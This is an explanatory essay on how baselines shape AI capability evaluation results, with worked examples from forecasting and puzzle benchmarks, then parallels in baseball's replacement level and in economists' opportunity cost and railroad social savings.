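# Baselines in AI capability evaluations: how they are chosen and why they shift over time

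## What a baseline does to an evaluation result

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, such as answering exam questions, writing software or predicting events. Evaluators compare the system's performance with that of an alternative, called a baseline (or comparator). The baseline may be a group of people, an earlier model, a simple rule such as guessing at random, or the tool that people used before. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) describes baselines as reference points and lists them separately from the task and the metric that turns the system's output into a number. Two evaluators can agree on the task, the metric and the score but still disagree about how good the system is because they are using different baselines.

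GPT-4.5, a language model that OpenAI released in February 2025, looks strong or weak at forecasting depending on the baseline. ForecastBench, a test that the Forecasting Research Institute runs, asks AI systems for the probabilities of future events and grades them with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over all questions. Lower scores are better. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, autumn 2025) reports a score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, after adjusting for the difficulty of the questions. That looks strong against the 0.25 earned by answering 50% to everything. It looks like ordinary progress against the 0.131 scored by GPT-4, a model from two years earlier. It looks weak against superforecasters, people with a record of unusual accuracy in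 forecasting tournaments, because GPT-4.5's score is about a quarter worse than their 0.081.

### Baselines, counterfactuals and things that resemble them

The counterfactual is what would have happened without the system. A baseline is often a stand-in for it, and sometimes a poor one. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, and on the main leaderboard the prompt for those questions includes a recent market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous forum analysis with published code, worked out what the price is worth. The unit is the Brier Index, a rescaling that Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, introduced so that always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Without the price, the institute's own test models scored 51.5; with it they scored 68.1. That is a handsome result beside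 the 50% rule. But a person who has the price and no model can simply use the price, and submitting it unchanged scores 70.93. For that person the models made the forecasts almost three points worse. (Studies of uplift, the difference between what people achieve with an AI system and without it, try to observe the counterfactual directly.)

Evaluators draw a baseline from a comparison pool, the set of people, models or methods that count as alternatives. Changing who or what is in the pool can make the same result look very different. Researchers have long graded Atari-playing programs on a scale where a random player gets 0% and a human reference player gets 100%. Rainbow, one such program, had a median of 200% across the games, well above the reference player but far below the median of about 4,400% that *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) reports for human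 world records. How evaluators summarise the pool matters too, though usually less. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) computed a Brier score of 0.1110 for the superforecasters' median forecast and 0.1123 for their mean forecast. The gap was larger for the general public, whose scores were 0.1450 and 0.1586.

A frozen baseline stays fixed at one date, while a rolling baseline is updated to whatever is available at the time of each evaluation. The Atari scale is frozen, and *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still uses the same human and random scores as fixed references. The superforecaster baseline is also frozen, since it comes from 39 people who made their forecasts once, in July 2024. A frozen baseline can serve as a unit of measurement. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) likens human data used this way to the metre or the degree Celsius,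 where the choice of unit matters little as long as everyone keeps to it. But a frozen baseline may not describe an alternative that anyone would choose today.

People also confuse baselines with benchmarks, pass marks and maximum scores. A benchmark is the set of tasks together with the scoring rule. A pass mark is a score chosen as good enough, and a maximum is the best score the rule allows. ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles, has a maximum of 100% and had a pass mark of 85% for its grand prize, which nobody had claimed by the end of the 2025 competition, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Its human figure of "100%" means that at least two people solved at least part of each task, as the forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed updated* points out. The figure therefore describes the tasks and is not a baseline, although it looks like one. The post's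 author knew of no human who had scored 100% on the 120 tasks behind the AI leaderboard. For the successor test, in which players must work out the rules of unfamiliar games, the foundation separates the baseline from the evidence that people can do the tasks. The evidence is that at least two testers completed every game, and the baseline is the number of actions the median tester needed on each level.

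### Difference, ratio and normalised score

Suppose a multiple-choice test has 100 questions with four options each. The system gets 60 right, the best existing tool gets 50, and guessing gets 25 on average. Evaluators have three common ways of reporting the system's result.

| Form | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | system − baseline = 60 − 50 | +10 points |
| Ratio | system ÷ baseline = 60 ÷ 50 | 1.20 |
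| Normalised score | (system − floor) ÷ (reference − floor) = (60 − 25) ÷ (50 − 25) | 1.40 |

The reference in the last row is another name for the baseline, and the floor is a second baseline that marks zero. The same test result can be accurately described as "ten points better", "20% better" or "40% better".

The difference keeps the units of the test. This is its main advantage, but it also limits comparison, because ten points on one test have no fixed relation to ten points on another. A ratio removes the units. *VISTA* (2026) divides the raw score in each of a set of games by the human median, so that the median human scores 100. But a ratio needs a meaningful zero. In the Atari game Pong, the random player averages −20.7 and the human player 14.6. A program that ties its opponent scores 0, so its ratio to the human score is also 0, even though it has covered 59% of the distance from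 random play to human play.

Designers also alter the ratio deliberately. On ARC-AGI-3, where fewer actions are better, the foundation divides the human's action count by the system's and squares the result. A system that needs 100 actions where the human needed 10 gets 1% for that level, and one that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, where a plain ratio would give 50%. The foundation also caps the score for each level, because a system that found a 2-action shortcut on a 20-action level would otherwise get a score high enough to dominate the average. A system can therefore finish levels and still score low because it uses too many actions.

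Normalising gives scores a common unit and a common zero, so it is the usual choice for averaging across unlike tasks. It also adds a second number that people can dispute, the reference score at the top of the scale. With the 50% rule (0.25) as the floor and a perfect forecaster as the reference, Bastani and colleagues calculate that GPT-4.5 has captured 60% of the possible improvement and superforecasters 68%. If superforecasters are the reference instead, GPT-4.5 has captured 88%.

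The normalised score is more sensitive to errors when the reference and the floor are close together, because an error of size *e* in the system's score shifts the normalised score by *e* ÷ (reference − floor). In the Atari game Boxing, the random player scores 0.1 and the human 12.1, so one extra point is worth 8.3 percentage points. In Private Eye, the two scores are 24.9 and 69,571.3, so one extra point is worth about a thousandth of a percentage point. An older version of the scale, which divided by the random player's score alone, also had problems with small denominators. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) reports that in Freeway, where random play scores almost nothing, ordinary scores of 10 to 20 turned into thousands.

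A score normalised against a baseline becomes unreliable when the baseline is close to the reference, as two alignment papers show. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) studied whether a strong model can learn well from a weaker model's labels. Its measure, "performance gap recovered", is the share of the gap between a floor and a reference that the strong model closes. The floor is the weak model's accuracy, and the reference is the strong model's accuracy when it learns from correct labels. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) applied this measure to two models of nearly equal strength. On a mathematics test, the floor was 0.116 and the reference 0.126, so a change of half a percentage point in accuracy moved the result by 50 percentage points. On a common-sense reasoning test, the floor was 0.894 and the reference 0.891. The gap was therefore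 negative, which gives a better model a worse score, and the paper rightly marks the measure as invalid. Reports should give the raw scores and the gap next to the normalised figure, and omit that figure when the gap is no larger than the noise.

### When the baseline moves and the system does not

The system's advantage, A, is its score, S, minus the baseline's score, B. Evaluators measure all three at two dates.

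A₁ = S₁ − B₁

A₂ = S₂ − B₂

A₂ − A₁ = (S₂ − S₁) − (B₂ − B₁)

The change in measured advantage equals the change in the system's score minus the change in the baseline's. People often forget this, and it explains most of the puzzles about shifting baselines. If the system from the multiple-choice test does not change for two years, while the best alternative gains ten points a year, the system's advantage over that alternative falls by twenty points.

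| | Start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Best alternative (rolling baseline) | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| Difference | +10 | 0 | −10 |
| Ratio | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Normalised score (floor 25) | 1.40 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Difference from frozen baseline of 50 | +10 | +10 | +10 |

In each year the change in the system is 0 and the change in the rolling baseline is +10, so the advantage falls by 10. Against the frozen baseline nothing happens at all. (For the ratio the same subtraction holds after taking logarithms, and for the normalised score it does too if the floor stays put and all the gaps are positive.)

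The general public's rank on ForecastBench fell even though its forecasts, made in 2024, did not change. In the first results, reported in *ForecastBench* (2024), the public's median forecast ranked second, behind the superforecasters, with a Brier score of 0.096 against 0.130 for GPT-4o. About a year later it ranked 22nd because newer models had moved past it.

A baseline can also change because somebody redefines it. On 14 April 2026, ARC Prize changed the human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 from the second-best tester on each level to the median tester, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). It had found that one lucky early choice by a top player could set a baseline that skill alone could not reach. Because the median is easier to match, scores rose for both humans and AI systems. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* puts the increase at about half a percentage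 point for each. Part of the increase came from a higher cap introduced the same day. None of it came from better systems, yet it was large compared with the leading models' scores, which were 0.5% or less at the time.

The identity holds only if both dates share one scale, and a change in scale is harder to notice than a change in baseline. Dominus noticed that the superforecasters' published index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, though none of their forecasts had changed. The index is rescaled based on the difficulty of the whole question pool, which had increased. Someone comparing the two published numbers would have wrongly concluded that human skill had declined.

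Projections also depend on whether the baseline moves. Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models trailed superforecasters by 0.020 Brier points and were improving by 0.016 a year. At that pace, the models would catch up in 15 months if superforecasters didn't improve. If superforecasters improved by 0.004 a year, perhaps by using AI themselves, it would take 20 months. In July 2026 the institute announced, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. It added that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and that the comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new human round for the autumn. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* had already raised similar objections. It argued that the AI systems now answer entirely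 different questions, and that with several of them entering every two weeks, one will eventually pass the human score by chance. Good Judgment sells superforecasting, so it has a stake in the answer, but its objection about dates is sound, and the institute acknowledges the same problem. The July 2026 result supports parity with the superforecasters of July 2024, but it is much weaker evidence of parity with the same people two years later, using current tools.

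### What a baseline has to specify

Anyone reporting a baseline should say which alternative it represents, what that alternative costs, under what conditions and as of what date it holds, and which decision it is meant to inform. The Atari world records show how the choice of alternative affects a result. Cost is easier to overlook. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists the price of a run next to the score, $26,000 in one set-up, while the human testers behind the baseline received about $130 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they solved. These amounts cover different quantities of work, so their ratio would be misleading, but a buyer would want to know both. An analyst who cares most about cost may choose replacement level, the performance of an alternative that is available immediately at minimal cost.

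Conditions can matter as much as the choice of alternative. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved more of its reasoning between steps, against the same human baseline. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes giving people and AI systems the same instructions, response format and tools. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications and resources they had, and how they were recruited. If there is no human baseline, it asks developers to explain why and give another point of reference.

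The last item in the list, the decision that the evaluation informs, determines most of the others. Carro and colleagues note that developers and regulators use capability evaluations to judge whether a system is safe to deploy, and that adopters use them to judge whether it can automate a particular task. A buyer considering the unchanged system in the table after two years should compare it with the best alternative then on sale at a similar price, which scores 70, and should not buy it. Someone forecasting AI progress should use the frozen baseline of 50, because the second term of the identity is then zero and any change in the advantage comes from a change in AI systems.

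A regulator's choice is harder. If the concern is what a system adds to the tools already in circulation, a rolling baseline is right, and a system that scores ten points below those tools adds little. But those tools may themselves be AI models, each of which the regulator cleared because it was only slightly better than the one before. If ten models in a row each improve by two points, the total gain is twenty points, but a comparison with a rolling baseline never shows more than two. A regulator who cares about the total gain has good reason to keep a baseline from before the first of those models.

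## Replacement level in baseball and other sports

The term "replacement level" comes from baseball, where analysts have argued for three decades about how good a cheap substitute is. A major league team plays 162 games a season and often has to replace a player who gets hurt or plays badly. It can promote someone from the minor leagues or sign a player no other team has kept. Wins above replacement (WAR) estimates how many more games a team won with a particular player than it would have won with such a substitute. Baumer, Jensen and Matthews (2015), in *openWAR*, explain the unit with Miguel Cabrera, a hitter worth about seven WAR. If an injury kept him out for a full season, his team should win about seven fewer games.

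Baseball-Reference's *WAR Comparison Chart* lists the earliest use of "Wins Above Replacement" (WAR) as 1992, when Brock Hanke published rankings of players by that measure in *The Baseball Sabermetric*. In 1995 Keith Woolner developed a similar measure, value over replacement player (VORP), which counts runs (baseball's points) instead of wins. Many versions of VORP set replacement level at about 80% of an average player's production, lower for catchers, who are scarce, and higher for first basemen. In 2008 the analyst Tom Tango published instructions that most versions of WAR now follow. Two statistics websites, FanGraphs and Baseball-Reference, then made WAR popular, but each calculated it differently. *There Is No Avoiding WAR*, an article in the statistics magazine *Chance*, contrasts this with batting average, which comes out the same for everyone who starts from the same data.

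### From runs to wins

Analysts first estimate how many runs a player added or saved compared with an average player. They then add the runs that separate an average player from a replacement. Baseball-Reference's *WAR Explained* gives the equation:

player − replacement = (player − average) + (average − replacement)

The average cancels out, so it is only a stepping stone. It is a convenient one because anybody can calculate it from the season's records, whereas the replacement is hypothetical. The gap between average and replacement is a rate, which analysts multiply by playing time. For hitters, playing time means plate appearances, or turns at bat. The last step converts runs to wins. About ten extra runs over a season bring one extra win, so

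WAR ≈ (runs above average + playing time × *r*) ÷ 10

where *r* is the average player's advantage over a replacement, in runs per plate appearance.

Baseball-Reference's 2012 figures for two retired players show how differently the two parts can contribute. Bill Mazeroski was a weak hitter and a superb fielder, and Mickey Mantle was one of the best hitters in the sport's history.

| | Mazeroski | Mantle |
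|---|---|---|
| Plate appearances | 8,379 | 9,907 |
| Runs above average | 34.9 | 785.6 |
| Runs for average over replacement | 280.5 | 271.1 |
| Total runs above replacement | 315.4 | 1,056.7 |
| WAR | 32.3 | 105.5 |

Over 17 seasons Mazeroski was barely better than average, and almost nine-tenths of his value comes from the gap between average and replacement, compared with about a quarter of Mantle's. If analysts moved the replacement level, both players would gain or lose a similar number of wins, but it would affect Mazeroski's reputation far more than Mantle's.

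### Why average is a poor baseline for value

FanGraphs' *Why Replacement Level?* uses two hitters from the 2012 season to show the problem with measuring players against the average. Zack Cozart, a regular for the Cincinnati Reds, produced 8.1 fewer runs than an average hitter would have in the same 600 plate appearances. Danny Worth, a reserve for the Detroit Tigers, was 2.9 runs below average in 90. Worth was the worse hitter, since at his rate he would have been 19 runs below average in 600 plate appearances. Cozart's total is lower only because his manager played him more often.

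A replacement baseline reverses the order. If a replacement is 20 runs worse than average over 600 plate appearances, roughly the rate in Mazeroski's figures, Cozart is at +11.9 runs and Worth at +0.1. These figures cover only batting. Dividing by playing time would also put Cozart ahead, but then a player with ten lucky plate appearances could lead the league. It would also leave out the value of Cozart filling 600 plate appearances that somebody had to take.

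The other reason is that average players are rare and earn well above the league's minimum salary. When a star gets hurt, Baseball-Reference notes, his team usually ends up with someone much worse than average. An average baseline therefore describes a substitute that most teams cannot get, and it misstates what they give up by playing the man they have. It also makes salaries harder to analyse, because an analyst must first work out what an average player costs. With a replacement baseline, zero WAR corresponds to roughly the minimum salary, so the analyst can price each further win directly.

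Average is the better baseline for judging how well a player used his chances. FanGraphs gives the example of a productive part-time player who may deserve a bigger role. His WAR will be low because he has hardly played, so a manager who relied on it would keep him on the bench.

### The 2013 agreement

Tango defined replacement level as the talent a team can get for the minimum salary on the open market, or by giving up very little in a trade. This definition doesn't specify a number, and for several years FanGraphs and Baseball-Reference used different ones. On 29 March 2013 they announced a common winning percentage of .294, or about 48 wins in 162 games, for a team made up entirely of replacement players.

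*Adjustment to WAR Replacement Level* (2013), a post signed "sean" on the blog of Sports Reference, the company behind Baseball-Reference, gives the arithmetic. There are 30 teams, each plays 162 games, and the average team wins half of them because every game has one winner and one loser. The total WAR for all players in a season is therefore

30 × 162 × (0.500 − 0.294) ≈ 1,000 wins

The same formula converts any other replacement level into a league total.

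| Replacement level | Share of games won | Wins in 162 games | Total WAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball-Reference before 2013 | .320 | 52 | 875 |
| Agreed level | .294 | 48 | 1,000 |
| Tango's 2008 instructions | .292 | 47 | 1,009 |
| FanGraphs before 2013, according to FanGraphs | .265 | 43 | 1,142 |
| FanGraphs before 2013, according to Sports Reference | .260 | 42 | 1,166 |

The two companies report different values for FanGraphs' earlier replacement level. FanGraphs' *Unifying Replacement Level* gives .265, and the Sports Reference post gives .260. The difference is less than one win per team per season, but it affects any estimate of how much of a player's revision the new baseline caused.

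### Three ways to find the level

Tango defines replacement level by price, so an obvious test is how cheap players perform. FanGraphs looked at 24 position players (everyone except pitchers) whom teams had signed to minor-league contracts or claimed on waivers, after other teams let them go, over one winter. Over the previous two seasons, these players had produced almost exactly zero WAR in more than 10,000 plate appearances. But FanGraphs calculated this before the agreement, when its replacement level was still .265. On the new scale, the same players would fall below zero, by up to eight wins in total. The sample is too small to settle which level is right, because 10,000 plate appearances amount to only about 17 full seasons of play, and luck could easily move the total by five or six wins. The players were also cheap partly because they had just played badly, so their previous two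 seasons probably understate what a team would get from them next.

Another test is to check the worst players who had long careers. If teams had kept someone below replacement level for 10 or 15 years when a better player was available for almost nothing, the level would probably be too high. FanGraphs found 628 players with at least 6,000 major-league plate appearances, and at a level of .294 all but one had positive career WAR. The exception, Alfredo Griffin, finished at −1.0 after 7,331 plate appearances, which is effectively zero. This suggests that .294 is not too high, but the test can't show whether a level is too low. A lower level would raise everyone's WAR, so .265 or .200 would pass as well. The test was also not fully independent of the choice of level, since Sports Reference gives reducing the number of long-serving players with negative WAR as one of its reasons for the change.

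Baumer and colleagues base replacement level on the number of major-league jobs. Each of the 30 teams had 25 players on its active roster for most of the season, which makes 750 jobs. Most teams used 13 for position players and 12 for pitchers. In openWAR, their open-source version of wins above replacement, the major leaguers are therefore the 390 position players with the most plate appearances and the 360 pitchers who faced the most batters. Everyone else who played that year is a replacement, which in 2012 meant 534 of 1,284 players.

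The program then gives each player a "shadow", an imaginary replacement with the same amount of playing time. The shadow's performance is the replacement group's average multiplied by the number of plays in which the real player took part. The player's WAR is the difference between his runs and his shadow's, divided by ten. WAR across the league totaled 1,166 wins in 2012 and 1,173 in 2013. Baumer and colleagues suggest that totals this similar may have some intrinsic meaning. The similarity is weak evidence for this, because even a bad rule should give similar totals when applied to the same 30 teams in consecutive years.

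The roster rule is also partly arbitrary. It sorts players by playing time, so a star who gets hurt in the first week counts as a replacement. If the league allowed 26 players per team, the cut-off would move from 750 to 780 and the replacement level would fall, though nobody's ability had changed. But the rule is explicit, and anyone can rerun it with a different cut-off. Baumer and colleagues did this and found that a larger replacement group, which includes better players, lowers the total to about 1,000.

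They also estimate uncertainty by resampling the plays of a season. In 2012 Mike Trout led Cabrera by about one win, but Cabrera came out ahead in nearly 32% of 3,500 simulated seasons. The simulations account for luck on the field but keep the definition of a replacement fixed, so the intervals don't include uncertainty about the baseline.

Yurko, Ventura and Horowitz (2018), in *nflWAR*, applied the roster method to American football, where roles are more specialised. They set a separate replacement level for each position, and separate levels for running with the ball and for catching it. With 32 teams and three running backs per team, for example, the 96 busiest running backs count as regulars, which left 52 of 148 as replacements in 2017. To estimate how well replacements play, they borrowed a method from hockey called "poor man's replacement", which treats everybody with little playing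 time as one player.

This method did not suit quarterbacks, because most teams rely on one all season and there is no long list of part-timers in which to set a cutoff. Yurko and colleagues tried two definitions. The first counts a quarterback as a replacement if he was involved in less than 10% of his team's quarterback plays, which covers 25 of the 71 quarterbacks. The second counts everyone except the 32 who threw a pass in the first quarter of their team's first game, which covers 39. The second definition generally gave quarterbacks lower WAR, probably because some of the back-ups it includes were better than the men who started the season. Yurko and colleagues called both definitions "far from perfect" and used the 10% rule for the rest of the paper.

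### How much the choice matters

A few months before the agreement, an ESPN columnist cited the pitcher Jack Morris's ratings as a sign that WAR was unreliable. Baseball-Reference gave Morris 39.3 WAR, which tied him for 145th among all pitchers, while FanGraphs gave him 56.9 and ranked him 75th. The two sites measure pitching differently, but FanGraphs found that both methods rated Morris slightly better than average, by almost the same margin. FanGraphs concluded that the gap came from the replacement level, and Morris's long career made it larger.

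After the change, the gap between the two sites' figures for Morris shrank from 20 WAR to 9, according to Sports Reference. The baseline therefore explained a little more than half of the gap, and the rest must come from other differences in method.

The effect grows with playing time because the baseline enters the formula as a rate. If the baseline is too low by some fraction of a run per plate appearance, it overstates the player's total by that much more every time he bats. Good and bad luck partly cancel out over a career, but an error in the baseline always has the same sign, so it keeps adding up. Baseball-Reference advises readers not to treat a gap of less than one or two wins in a season as definitive. A dispute over the baseline usually changes a single season's total by less than that, but over twenty seasons it can become the largest source of disagreement.

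In FanGraphs' revised figures, Mike Trout, who then had only 774 plate appearances, went from 10.8 WAR to 10.7, while Luis Aparicio, with 11,230, fell from 63.5 to 49.3. Playing time can't fully explain the difference, because at Aparicio's rate of loss per plate appearance, Trout would have lost about one win. Aparicio's drop is also larger than the new baseline would produce. Raising the baseline from .260 to .294 lowers each team's total by 5.5 WAR a season, and a team bats about 6,100 times a season. Even if hitters absorbed the entire reduction, Aparicio would have lost about 10 wins, but he lost 14.2. Either FanGraphs' earlier baseline was even lower for older seasons or something else in the calculation changed at the same time.

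A shared baseline makes other disagreements easier to find. Before the sites adopted one, they reported 13.9 and 7.2 WAR over three seasons for the outfielder B.J. Upton. Afterward they reported 10.7 and 7.3. Baseball-Reference also publishes a version of WAR that treats everyone as an average fielder, which gave Upton 10.6. The remaining dispute was therefore about his fielding, which people who had watched him play could debate.

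Baseball-Reference applied the new level to past seasons as well as future ones, so Pete Rose, who had retired in 1986, gained about 5 WAR. Anyone comparing a figure published before March 2013 with a later one first needs to put both on the same scale. The revision also applied a definition based on market prices to seasons when there was little market for players, because until the mid-1970s a team could keep a player from signing elsewhere for as long as it wanted him. Estimating what a minimum-salary player would have contributed in 1920 therefore partly involves imagining a transaction that the rules did not allow.

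### When the pool of players changes

WAR is a rolling baseline because it compares players with the league they played in. If every player in the majors improved by the same amount, the average team would still win half its games and nobody's WAR would change. Baseball-Reference adjusts the replacement level to keep each league's total steady from year to year. This makes WAR good for comparing players within a season but poor for judging whether players in general are getting better.

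The pool of players can differ even within one season. Games between the two major leagues had shown that the American League was stronger than the National. When Baseball-Reference set replacement level at an overall winning percentage of .320, it expected a replacement team to win 48 games in the American League and 56 in the National. The same performance relative to the league average therefore earned more WAR in the American League. FanGraphs did not make this adjustment. The 2013 agreement set the total WAR for a season but let each site decide how to divide it between the leagues.

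Replacement level changes more over decades. The major leagues had 16 teams in the 1950s and have 30 now, which by itself lowers replacement level because teams have to go further down the list of available talent to fill their rosters. Growth in the talent pool pushes it back up. The population has grown, the majors began to admit Black players in 1947, and teams now recruit heavily in Latin America.

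Yan, Burgos and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing baseball players across eras via novel Full House Modeling*, tried to account for these changes by estimating how many people each season's players came from. They started with the number of men aged 20 to 29 in the Northeast and Midwest of the United States, where the sport began. They divided that by the share of major leaguers born there, which raises the figure as teams recruit from elsewhere. Then they adjusted for wars, racial segregation and the public's interest in baseball. The estimated pool grew from 2.5 million people in 1920 to 11.2 million in 2001.

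The model assumes that the players in the majors are the most talented people in the pool, and that the best statistics belong to the most talented player, the second-best to the next, and so on. It also assumes that talent has the same distribution in every era. The best of 11 million people should then be better than the best of 2.5 million, unless the earlier player was much further ahead of his rivals. For the leader in a given statistic, the talent score is approximately

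(*N* ÷ (1 − *u*))^(1/1.16)

Here *N* is the size of the pool, and *u* runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for players who stand further above the rest. The 1.16 comes from the assumed distribution of talent, in which a few people have far more than everyone else.

Babe Ruth's home-run hitting in 1920 has a *u* of 0.985, and Barry Bonds' in 2001 has a *u* of 0.960, so Ruth dominated his contemporaries more. But *N* ÷ (1 − *u*) is about 168 million for Ruth and 280 million for Bonds, so Bonds gets the higher score. In the last step, the model converts each score into the statistics a player with that much talent would have produced in a common setting, the National League from 1977 to 1989, excluding the strike-shortened 1981 season.

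League expansion and the growth of the talent pool can roughly offset each other. Yan and colleagues estimate that a player worth 2 WAR in 2023 would have been worth only slightly more in the 1950s, although the pool was far smaller then. With 16 teams instead of 30, the league had fewer weak players for him to outperform.

The all-time rankings depend heavily on the pool estimate. Yan and colleagues repeated the analysis with four alternative estimates, all of which favour players from earlier eras. Each score below is the average of a player's career WAR and his total WAR from his seven best seasons, after adjusting for era.

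| Estimate of the talent pool | Ruth | Bonds |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 95.5 (4th) | 106.2 (1st) |
| More weight on people who call baseball their favourite sport | 100.3 (4th) | 106.5 (1st) |
| Only people who call it their favourite sport | 105.8 (2nd) | 105.2 (3rd) |
| Interest of 90% until 1949, then falling | 112.2 (1st) | 106.5 (2nd) |
| Same pool size in every year | 117.1 (1st) | 107.0 (4th) |

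Bonds' score hardly changes, while Ruth's varies by more than 20 points. With a constant pool, Cap Anson, who played from 1871 to 1897, rises from outside the top 25 to seventh. A constant pool is hard to defend, since it ignores both integration and recruitment from abroad. The estimates of interest in baseball are a more serious weakness. Yan and colleagues know of no survey on the subject from before 1937, so they had to guess for the whole of Ruth's career. When they checked their estimate against the number of players from the Dominican Republic, Puerto Rico and Venezuela, it matched well only from about 2005. The model is good evidence that a ranking which ignores the talent pool overrates the early stars, but it can't be used to measure precisely by how much.

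### Measurement and convention

Analysts' measurements have narrowed replacement level to a range. Nobody proposes that cheap substitutes would win half their games, and the levels that the two sites used before 2013 differ by only about ten wins per team per season. FanGraphs described those levels as opposite ends of the defensible spectrum. Within that range, the choice of .294 depends a good deal on convention. Baumer and colleagues call it ad hoc and suspect that the appeal of a round 1,000 mainly explains it. FanGraphs replies that it did not choose the number solely as a compromise and that the number is very close to Tango's original.

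The direct estimates are closer to FanGraphs' old level than to the new one. The 24 cheap players came out at zero when the baseline was .265, and openWAR's total of 1,166 wins in 2012 corresponds to .260. Neither result is precise enough to show that .294 is wrong. The sites might well have chosen a lower number if they had wanted only to measure what freely available players can do. But they also wanted a shared scale and fewer long careers with negative totals, which were reasonable goals for a published statistic.

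The exact replacement level does not affect a comparison between two players with the same playing time in the same league, because the same amount is subtracted from both. It does matter for comparing a long career with a short one, for converting wins into salaries, and for deciding whether to keep a weak regular. For that last decision, a team can improve on the league-wide figure by estimating how well the players it could sign that week would play.

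## The next-best alternative in economics

Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative that a choice rules out. A sports team estimates it when comparing a weak regular player with the players it could sign that week. Suppose a farmer can make a profit of $500 from a field by planting wheat, $450 by planting corn, or $400 by renting it to a neighbour. The opportunity cost of planting wheat is $450. The $400 rent isn't added, because the farmer couldn't have both planted corn and rented out the field. Wheat therefore earns him $50 more than his next-best option. If corn prices rise and corn would now earn $520, wheat earns him $20 less than corn would, even though his harvest and income haven't changed.

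### Ricardo's theory of rent

In 1817 the English economist David Ricardo used this kind of comparison to explain farmland rent. He imagined three fields that yield 100, 90 and 80 quarters of grain (a quarter is eight bushels) for the same labour and capital. As long as land as good as the first field is free, nobody will pay rent for it. Once the population has grown enough for farmers to need the second field, a farmer does equally well by working that field for free or by paying 10 quarters to rent the first. Competition between farmers then raises the first field's rent to 10 quarters. When farmers start to use the third field, the first field's rent rises to 20 quarters and the second field's rises from zero to 10.

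Prices also change. Suppose each field costs £360 to work, including an ordinary profit for the farmer. The price of grain has to cover that cost on the worst field in use, or nobody would farm that field.

| Worst field in use | Its yield (quarters) | Price per quarter | Rent of the best field, in grain | Rent of the best field, in money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | £3.60 | 0 | £0 |
| Second | 90 | £4.00 | 10 | £40 |
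| Third | 80 | £4.50 | 20 | £90 |

The best field yields 100 quarters throughout. Its rent in grain doubles between the second and third rows because the alternative has got worse, and its rent in money more than doubles because each quarter also sells for more. If cheap imports then let farmers abandon the third field, the best field's rent drops back to £40.

The zero point in Ricardo's theory is an opportunity cost, because the third field earns no rent only if it has no other use. If a shepherd would pay £20 for it, the grain farmer has to match him. The price of grain then rises to £4.75, and the best field's rent rises to £115.

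Distance from the market lowers the rent of land, as poor soil does, because the farmer has to pay to move the crop. A new railroad can therefore raise the rent of remote land and lower the rent of land near a city, where local farmers used to be the only suppliers. This is why land values became evidence in a long dispute over how much railroads had contributed to American growth.

### The social saving of American railroads

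By 1960 many historians believed that the American economy could not have grown as it did without railroads. The freight figures seemed to support them. Boats carried about six times as much as railroads in the early 1850s, but by 1889 railroads carried about five times as much as boats. Fogel (1962), in *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth*, objected that such figures show only that railroads were cheaper. In his example, a Chicago merchant makes 9 cents on each 90-cent bushel of wheat. A railroad that charges 2 cents a bushel less than the boats would raise the merchant's profit by 22%, which is enough to move all the wheat onto trains. Yet the country would save only $3.3 million, in an economy that produced about $12 billion a year. Chicago Booth's *What If Railroads Didn’t Change the World?* suggests asking "What is it substituting for?" about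 any successful innovation.

Fogel's measure, the social saving, is the extra amount society would have had to pay to do the same things without the innovation. Leunig (2010), in *Social Savings*, a survey of the method, gives the formula as

social saving = (c₀ − c₁) × Q₁

where c₀ is the cost per unit with the old technology, c₁ is the cost with the new one, and Q₁ is the quantity people use once they have the new one. If a million people pay $8 for something that would otherwise cost $10, the social saving is $2 million.

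Fogel first applied the measure to food shipped from the Midwest to the East and South in 1890. He calculated what it would have been if wagons had been the only alternative to railroads. Wagons cost about 25 cents per ton-mile and railroads less than one cent. Fogel took the difference as 25 cents and multiplied it by 12.7 million tons of wheat and corn and an average trip of 900 miles, which gives about $2.9 billion. With livestock and road upkeep, he put the total at $4 billion, more than a third of gross national product (GNP).

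But merchants could have used boats. Every Midwestern city that collected the crop lay on a navigable waterway, and so did 39 of the 43 most important destinations, although seven of those were on routes that railroads had driven out of use. Shipping by boat cost less per ton-mile than shipping by train, but boats took longer routes, lost more cargo and could not run for about five months of the year. After allowing for these drawbacks, Fogel estimated the social saving at about 1% of national income. Both calculations cover the same railroads, crop and year, but the choice of alternative changes the answer by a factor of thirty or more.

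Comparing railroads with the next-best alternative also changes which lines look valuable. Leunig reports that Albert Fishlow, who studied the period before the Civil War, attributed only 8% of the total saving to the trunk lines. Those lines carried a large share of the traffic, but most of them ran where canals already did, so they saved less than the lines that replaced wagons.

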